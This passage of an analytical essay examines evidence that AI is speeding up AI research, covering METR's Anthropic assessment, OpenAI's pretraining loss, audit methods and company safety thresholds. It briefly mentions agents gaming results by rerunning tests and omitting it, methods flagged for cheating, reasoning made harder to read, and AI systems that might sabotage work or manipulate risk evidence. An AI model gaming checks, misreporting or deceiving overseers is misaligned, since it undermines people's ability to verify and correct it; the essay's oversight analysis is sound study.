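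The weak point is the assumption that a line of code today is worth as much as a line of the old code. Anthropic itself says that eight times almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI may write more lines to do the same job. If it writes 1.83 times as many, a figure Kwa takes from an earlier METR experiment and calls sketchy, the researcher's gain falls to about two times. People may also write code they barely need, or use agents because it is fun. After considering these problems, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5 times. Researchers' own impressions aren't reliable enough to settle the question, because open-source developers in that METR experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

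### Routine and exceptional researchers

Kwa also separates low-stakes code, which AI speeds up a great deal, from high-stakes code, which it speeds up less. If coding time was originally split evenly between the two, the eightfold rise implies that low-stakes code became about 23 times faster and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. The researcher's overall gain is then 2.5 instead of 2.8, because the smaller speedup in high-stakes code limits the gain from faster low-stakes code.

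The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose a research group depends equally on routine researchers, who carry out well-understood work, and exceptional ones, who find the ideas worth pursuing. Let *R* and *E* be how many times more each group produces with AI. If the two kinds of work are hard to substitute, a reasonable formula is

total gain = 1 / (½ / *R* + ½ / *E*).

If AI makes the routine researchers 20 times as productive and doesn't help the exceptional ones, the total gain is a factor of 1.9, and it can never exceed 2 however productive the routine researchers become. If AI also doubles what the exceptional researchers produce, the total gain is a factor of 3.6.

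The economists' reply is limited because a routine researcher can spend less time coding and more time thinking, but cannot simply decide to have exceptional ideas. Iyer argues that research taste varies enormously between the best researchers and the rest, so doubling the number of researchers does not double their output. If so, AI that substitutes for ordinary staff would speed up research only up to a limit that depends on a small number of people. AI could still raise that limit by letting those people test more of their ideas.

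### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These models describe possible effects. The best public source for measured effects is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

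The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, which Anthropic adapted from one by Epoch AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimates:

| Models and analysis | Rate of progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
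| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The benchmarks are also nearly too easy for the newest models, so differences between them are harder to measure.

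METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and stresses that this is very uncertain. The rate of progress rose by 0.9 times the old rate, so AI's share of the increase would be about 0.7, enough to make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's staff used AI in both of the periods compared, so the speed-up relative to working without AI could be higher.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks. The last two would have been especially useful here, because progress in algorithms is a direct measure of new techniques and the bottlenecks would show which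 work AI still cannot speed up.

Anthropic's own public estimate was slightly lower. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts how the company's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but still short of twofold. A confidential edition put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Others had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, mentions that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

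### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. But a company also uses computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks experimental computing power accounts for much of the acceleration. If AI lets researchers test twice as many ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy or reassign the computing power to test them. With Greenblatt's exponents, labour would then get 55% of the credit and computing power 45%. Applying labour's 55% share to METR's 80% would attribute 44% of the acceleration to AI.

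The argument depends on how cheaply Anthropic could get more computing power. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) notes that if the price rose steeply as the company used more, AI would deserve more of the credit. It also quotes a staff member METR interviewed, who said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". The quote supports Tadepalli's view that computing power matters, and suggests that AI has removed a bottleneck in coding but not the one in ideas.

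The change may also have come from a new training method. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist makes this case in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which use large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have gained from the same method later. Epoch AI also found that the earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined.

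METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. A new training method should raise the rate of progress once and then leave it steady, while AI assistance should keep raising the rate as the models improve. The data so far don't clearly favour either explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits quite well.

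### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of measurement. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so better predictions give a lower loss.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, held out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR with a colleague in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

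The earlier rate was unusually low, so a sevenfold change in this rate does not mean that research has become seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through later stages of training that this measure leaves out. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

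The sudden fall may also be mostly the result of human research. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. On this account, a backlog of human ideas and computing power took effect all at once. gw does not claim to know this is true, but argues that METR should have considered it as the default explanation.

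The broader capability indices do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. A model could then predict text much better without improving equally on tasks that let it reason at length. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) presents a similar curve from Anthropic, in which its models' loss falls over time, and warns that loss does not capture reinforcement learning.

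The record is therefore good evidence that pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from new techniques rather than larger training runs, since both reduce the loss. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, which would count as new techniques, could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

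### Whether acceleration needs the upper tiers

Anthropic's progress accelerated while AI remained poor at inventing training methods. In InnovationEval, the best model that had not seen the training method SDPO achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life". Kwa quotes Anthropic as saying in April that the acceleration was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

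The arithmetic suggests that faster routine work could be enough to make progress 1.7 times as fast. If computing power for experiments has not changed, the formula with equal exponents implies that labour must be about 2.9 times as productive to produce that speed-up. This is close to the first example, in which AI makes 70% of the work ten times faster and raises output 1.6-fold. If computing power grew in step with labour, as Tadepalli expects, AI would need to make that 70% only about 2.4 times faster.

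AI may increase the supply of new techniques without inventing any, because people can invent them faster when agents test their ideas. If an experienced researcher can try ten training methods in the time it used to take to try one, they will find more that work. Benchmarks such as InnovationEval don't measure this effect because they test what AI can invent by itself.

However, faster routine work can speed up research only up to a limit. With *f* = 0.7, labour can become at most 3.3 times as productive, which raises output only 1.8-fold if computing power is fixed. Progress at 1.7 times the old rate is already close to that limit. To go much faster, a company would need more computing power, better techniques, or AI that takes over part of the remaining 30%, which includes choosing problems and judging results. The 25-fold speed-up that *AI 2027* assumes for a superhuman AI researcher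 would require AI to affect at least 96% of the work, even with unlimited computing power.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which gives some reason to doubt that the ceiling is so near. Researchers may be shifting towards work that takes less time with AI, as Kwa's model allows, or *f* may already be higher than 70%. The redacted evidence might show which explanation is correct.

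Acceleration could also sustain itself if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next one. Suppose every new generation of AI requires 8% more work than the last. The gaps between generations slowly lengthen if each one makes research 6% faster, but shrink if each makes it 10% faster. METR's *Notes* describes a July 2026 paper that models whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration. Routine experiments can contribute to the feedback, but they add less as they approach the ceiling, while better techniques have no such fixed limit.

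These measurements provide little evidence about paradigm-level theory, because METR's index covers well-specified tasks and OpenAI's loss measures how well models predict code. If Clark is right that AI research seldom depends on radical new ideas, AI research could accelerate for years without a new theory. But a field that is stuck because it has the wrong concepts might gain little from the same tools. In physics, for example, faster calculations would help researchers work out the consequences of existing proposals for quantum gravity, but if none of those proposals is right, researchers would mostly learn sooner that they need a new one.

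## What each tier requires of human oversight

When research goes twice as fast, people have half as long to check each result before other work depends on it. The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 describes how AI companies now divide research between agents and people. Agents write code, run experiments and, in some projects, test their own ideas, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace efforts to test models and develop safeguards. The tier determines what people need to check and who can check it.

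### Auditing routine experiments

A routine experiment produces a claim about something that has already happened, such as one classifier scoring higher than another. To check it, an auditor needs the data, the code, a log of what the agent did, and the random seeds (the numbers that make a run's random choices exactly repeatable). If the agent reran a test until it got a good score and left this out of its write-up, the auditor can see the extra runs in the log.

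Outsiders often can't get these records. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. For most systems, an outsider can rerun the program but can't find out what happened in the original run. Older systems were sometimes easier to audit. The robot scientist Adam, for example, recorded its hypotheses and the source of each piece of evidence in a machine-readable form.

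Auditors don't have to repeat every experiment. If a share *d* of the experiments is flawed and the auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one flaw is

1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*.

If 10% of items are flawed, an auditor who checks 22 at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one flawed item. If 2.4% are flawed, which is the share of methods that a monitor flagged for cheating in Anthropic's August alignment study, the auditor needs to check about 95 for the same chance. After the auditor finds one, someone still has to look for the rest.

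Most engineers who know the field could do this work, and AI systems can read far more logs than people can. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, sets a goal of logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs. The AI would look for security problems, worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that conflicts with Anthropic's published principles for its models.

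Laboratory experiments take more work to audit because the evidence is partly physical. Ding and colleagues give the example of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly. Someone had to examine the measurements of the samples to settle this, and rerunning A-Lab's software would not have been enough. The AI's own assessment is no substitute for that examination. ChemCrow's developers found that GPT-4, the model behind their chemistry agent, could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own work.

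### Testing new techniques

Reviewers have to try a new technique on new data and larger models, because rerunning the original experiment can't confirm that it works elsewhere. They also have to check what else the technique changes. In the August alignment study, the methods that reduced bad behaviour also made the models worse at following instructions.

Suppose a reviewer tests a training method by training models with and without it in four settings, doing each run five times to average out chance. That makes 40 runs. The whole test takes 20 GPU-hours if each run takes half an hour on one GPU, but 40,000 if each run takes 1,000 GPU-hours. This gives developers a strong incentive to test on small models and hope that the result holds for large ones. It doesn't always hold. Anthropic found that a method its agents had developed for supervising stronger models did not transfer cleanly to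 full-scale models.

People also need to check whether techniques for training AI make the resulting models harder to understand. Suppose an agent finds a method that lets a model reach the same answers with half as much written reasoning. The method would save computing power without lowering scores on ordinary benchmarks, but people who wanted to know why the model had done something would have less to read. An automated search will tend to favour such a method unless it also scores methods on how easily people can follow the model's reasoning.

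Far fewer people can make this check than can rerun an experiment. Anthropic plans to use mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model, and to test its own auditing methods by trying to defeat them. Both require specialist skills and access to the model. When a company keeps a technique secret, only its staff and the reviewers it admits can examine it. A side effect they miss may also spread to later models. AISI points out that the more research AI does, the more each generation shapes the next.

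### Understanding machine-made proofs

People can oversee a paradigm-level theory only if they can follow it. No AI system has yet produced one that scientists accept, but mathematics shows the difficulty, because a program can check a proof before anyone understands it. The Riemann hypothesis is still unproven, but a program could conceivably verify a 17-million-line proof of it that no mathematician understood.

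Mathematicians have had much more success with another result from OpenAI's October release, its model's proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. The Riemann zeta function belongs to a family called *L*-functions, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers interact with other numbers. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a real number very close to 1 at which one of these functions equals zero, far from where the zeros should be if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Such a zero would have greatly disrupted the expected behaviour of the primes and allowed mathematicians to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

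Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians posted simpler and simpler versions of the proof over the next few weeks. Ben Green of the University of Oxford worked one out in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Other people used Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to simplify Green's version further. One of them, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, was trying to use more elementary methods, which shortened the proof to three pages.

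Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who put together another version, generally avoids reading papers written by AI. Kerr asks an AI system to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details alone, and goes back with more questions when stuck.

Using AI to explain AI's work is much safer in mathematics than it sounds, because a reader can check each step of a proof. Kerr doesn't have to trust the AI's explanation. Even if AI wrote all three pages of a proof like Barreto's, a number theorist could still confirm every line.

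This approach may not work for every proof. This one has a short version that relies mostly on classical methods, but nobody knows whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does. The effort also depended on people who already knew the subject well. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal had spent decades trying to prove the same result, and told Quanta Magazine that seeing it done was "quite emotional".

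If AI solves the problems that used to train mathematicians, fewer people may develop the skills to simplify the next proof. Green helped organise a Royal Society meeting on how mathematicians should respond to AI. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports that he opened it by saying there was potential for a golden age, but that much of what mathematicians value was under threat.

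### Fields without a mechanical check

Researchers in other fields could copy part of Kerr's method. After asking an AI system to explain a new theory of gravity, a physicist could work through the equations by hand. This would show whether the theory's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions describe the real world.

Checking work by reading a short write-up is riskier when the evidence lies outside the text. A three-page proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, but a reader can't tell from a three-page summary of an experiment whether the agent ran it properly. Making the summary clearer would make it more persuasive but wouldn't make the result more likely to be true.

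Ding and colleagues rank the ways of checking research, with formal proof checkers at the top, followed by programs that test whether code works and by physical measurements. Human judgement is near the bottom, along with a model's own assessment. A new theory in biology or economics would probably need several of these checks. People could ask the AI system for predictions that contradict the existing theory, record them before anyone collects the data, and then test them with measurements. People would still have to judge whether the new concepts were worth adopting.

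### Delegating alignment research

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, includes work that is easy to check and work that is very hard to check. Researchers can use a benchmark to measure how often a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, but not to determine whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so once it has more power, or what it should mean for an AI system to defer to people who know less than it does.

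The case for handing the measurable problems to agents is fairly strong after Anthropic's August study, in which the agents were both effective and cheap. Delegating this work would give the few people who can make progress on conceptual questions more time for them.

Companies may extend the same trust to work nobody can score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that persuasive but wrong research of this kind could pass. Experts caught the errors in the two agent-written papers they rejected in July, but both papers were about machine learning experiments, and the reviewers had already worked on the same questions. Experts are less dependable judges of which safety proposals are worth pursuing, as their disagreements over the TASTE benchmark showed.

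Adding AI reviewers may help less than it seems to. If each of three reviewers misses 20% of serious errors and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given serious error only 0.8% of the time. But if the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they could all miss it close to 20% of the time. If that model also wrote the research, it may tend to make the same errors that its copies overlook.

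Anthropic's policy warns that once AI has automated AI research, AI systems might produce much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments and might also be good at deception. It says companies should then demand very strong evidence and consider whether AI systems have manipulated it.

One way to oversee conceptual work is to try to make it measurable. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, one of the five tasks used a collection of conceptual arguments with ratings. A model's score on such a task shows how well it matches the ratings, so the score is useful only to the extent that the ratings are right. For now, it seems reasonable to delegate problems that have a hidden test, and not to treat success on them as evidence about problems without one.

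### How companies define their thresholds

Leading AI companies have said in advance which research abilities would require stronger safeguards. The table covers definitions from OpenAI (April 2025), Anthropic (July 2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version).

| Company | The threshold is met when | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Mostly routine experiments and engineering |
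| OpenAI, "Critical" | An agent surpasses human research scientists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | All tiers, or the pace of progress |
| Anthropic, substitution | AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost | All the work those staff do |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI has automated research | The pace of progress |
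| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | The pace of progress |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | All the work that team does |

None of these thresholds mentions new theories. The closest is OpenAI's threshold for an agent that surpasses research scientists, because such an agent would presumably have to be good at inventing techniques and choosing problems.

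OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches "High" before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also have safeguards in place during development. Anthropic plans strong security, detailed logs and outside review, but says it cannot promise to meet its recommendations for the whole industry if competitors do not.

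Anthropic used to have a threshold for first-tier work. Anthropic (2026) records that in March 2025 the company separated the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research from the ability to accelerate progress dramatically. On 10 February 2026 the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy, and the July version has no entry-level threshold.

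That version does have a separate threshold for AI systems that companies rely on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage their work. This threshold depends on how much access and independence a system has, so it can apply to one that does only routine research.

### Whether the thresholds trigger too late

A threshold based on upper-tier work will trigger late if routine work alone can speed up progress. METR (2026) made a similar criticism in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. The report concluded that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It also said the argument left out that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

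Thresholds based on pace avoid this problem, but the required pace matters. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each normally contribute a threefold gain a year, or ninefold together. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of gains in one, which is an 81-fold gain. If computing power for training still contributes only threefold, algorithms have to contribute 27-fold, or three years of their normal progress.

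By the same calculation, OpenAI's fivefold pace requires nine years of normal progress in algorithms each year. The table uses the bottleneck formula to show the smallest share of research labour that AI would have to affect in two cases. Both cases keep the earlier assumption that labour and experimental computing power matter equally.

| Pace of AI progress | Pace of progress in algorithms | Share of labour, if computing power for experiments grows as fast as labour | Share of labour, if it stays fixed |
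|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 67% | 89% |
| 5 times | 9 times | 89% | 99% |

If routine experiments take up 70% of the work, automating them could be just enough to double the pace, if the company also gets much more computing power for experiments. Even with that computing power, it could not increase the pace fivefold. OpenAI's pace threshold would therefore be very hard to reach until AI had taken over much of inventing techniques and choosing problems. These figures assume that researchers can't substitute one kind of work for another, so the real shares may be lower.

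*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It estimates that about three years' worth of progress could build up before the "Critical" threshold triggers, in seven months at five times the normal speed. It also criticizes OpenAI for not clearly defining "generational improvement" and for having no outside evaluators for self-improvement in its GPT-5.5 safety report.

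The post suggests halting when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, reaches two months (about 330 working hours). If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach that level in about October 2027. This threshold would track first-tier work and would be easier to measure than the pace of progress, but METR's estimates are least certain for long tasks. AI might also reach the threshold by being good at long software tasks while still being poor at research.

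An early threshold also slows down a company's useful work, including its safety research, because strong security and restrictions on staff begin sooner. If the threshold is crossed well before there is any serious danger, people may start to ignore it.

### METR's review of the July models

In the first real test of Anthropic's acceleration threshold, the company's August 2026 risk report put the speed-up below a doubling, although Brinsa quotes the private version as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which appears to be that doubling.

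Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. Cotra was writing in a personal capacity, not for METR, and had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's two conclusions about July are consistent, because an early warning threshold is supposed to trigger while the risk is still low. A doubling may therefore be about the right level. The delay in measuring it is a bigger problem. METR published its view on 5 November, 113 days after the date it was assessing. At the current rate, METR's time horizon doubles in about 110 days, so Anthropic may have had much more capable models by the time the public learned about July's.

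Part of the delay comes from the lack of good tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the conclusion in Anthropic's February risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because its models had reached the top of most autonomy tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August Anthropic's clearest tests no longer registered improvements.

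Outside tests have similar limits. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it had made poor choices on an open-ended task. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten working days and said its work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold.

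Anthropic's policy also gives the company a large say in when outsiders get involved. It requires a full external review only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report omits important information. The trust that helps govern the company can request a review at other times. But if Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, that decision would not automatically trigger the review most likely to correct the mistake.

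Even a thorough review can leave the public dependent on the reviewer. METR said the redactions in its November assessment forced readers to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena would let legislators see the evidence without exposing it to competitors, as long as the legislators kept it confidential.

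### A waiting period between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would give reviewers more time. Leading companies would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

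*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to control. The objection has some force, because a large company can pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than a new competitor can. However, a law could exempt smaller developers.

Another objection appears in Anthropic's own policy. If one developer pauses and others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. A national law would solve this for domestic developers but not foreign ones. Lawmakers would also have to define "much stronger", and companies could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

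METR had access for 78 days when it worked at Anthropic, so reviewers could fit a similar investigation into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Auditors could check logs and rerun a sample of experiments well within either period. Testing a new training technique on large models might take the whole wait, and waiting would do little good if nobody ran those tests.

A fixed wait suits new theories least. Mathematicians simplified the proof about Landau–Siegel zeros within about a month, but they can't say how long the Riemann hypothesis will take. If an AI system based its successor's design on ideas that people could not follow, they might be no better able to judge those ideas after 90 days. Regulators could instead let the company proceed only when independent experts could explain why the design should be safe. That might take years, and companies would have a strong reason to argue that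 good test results were enough.
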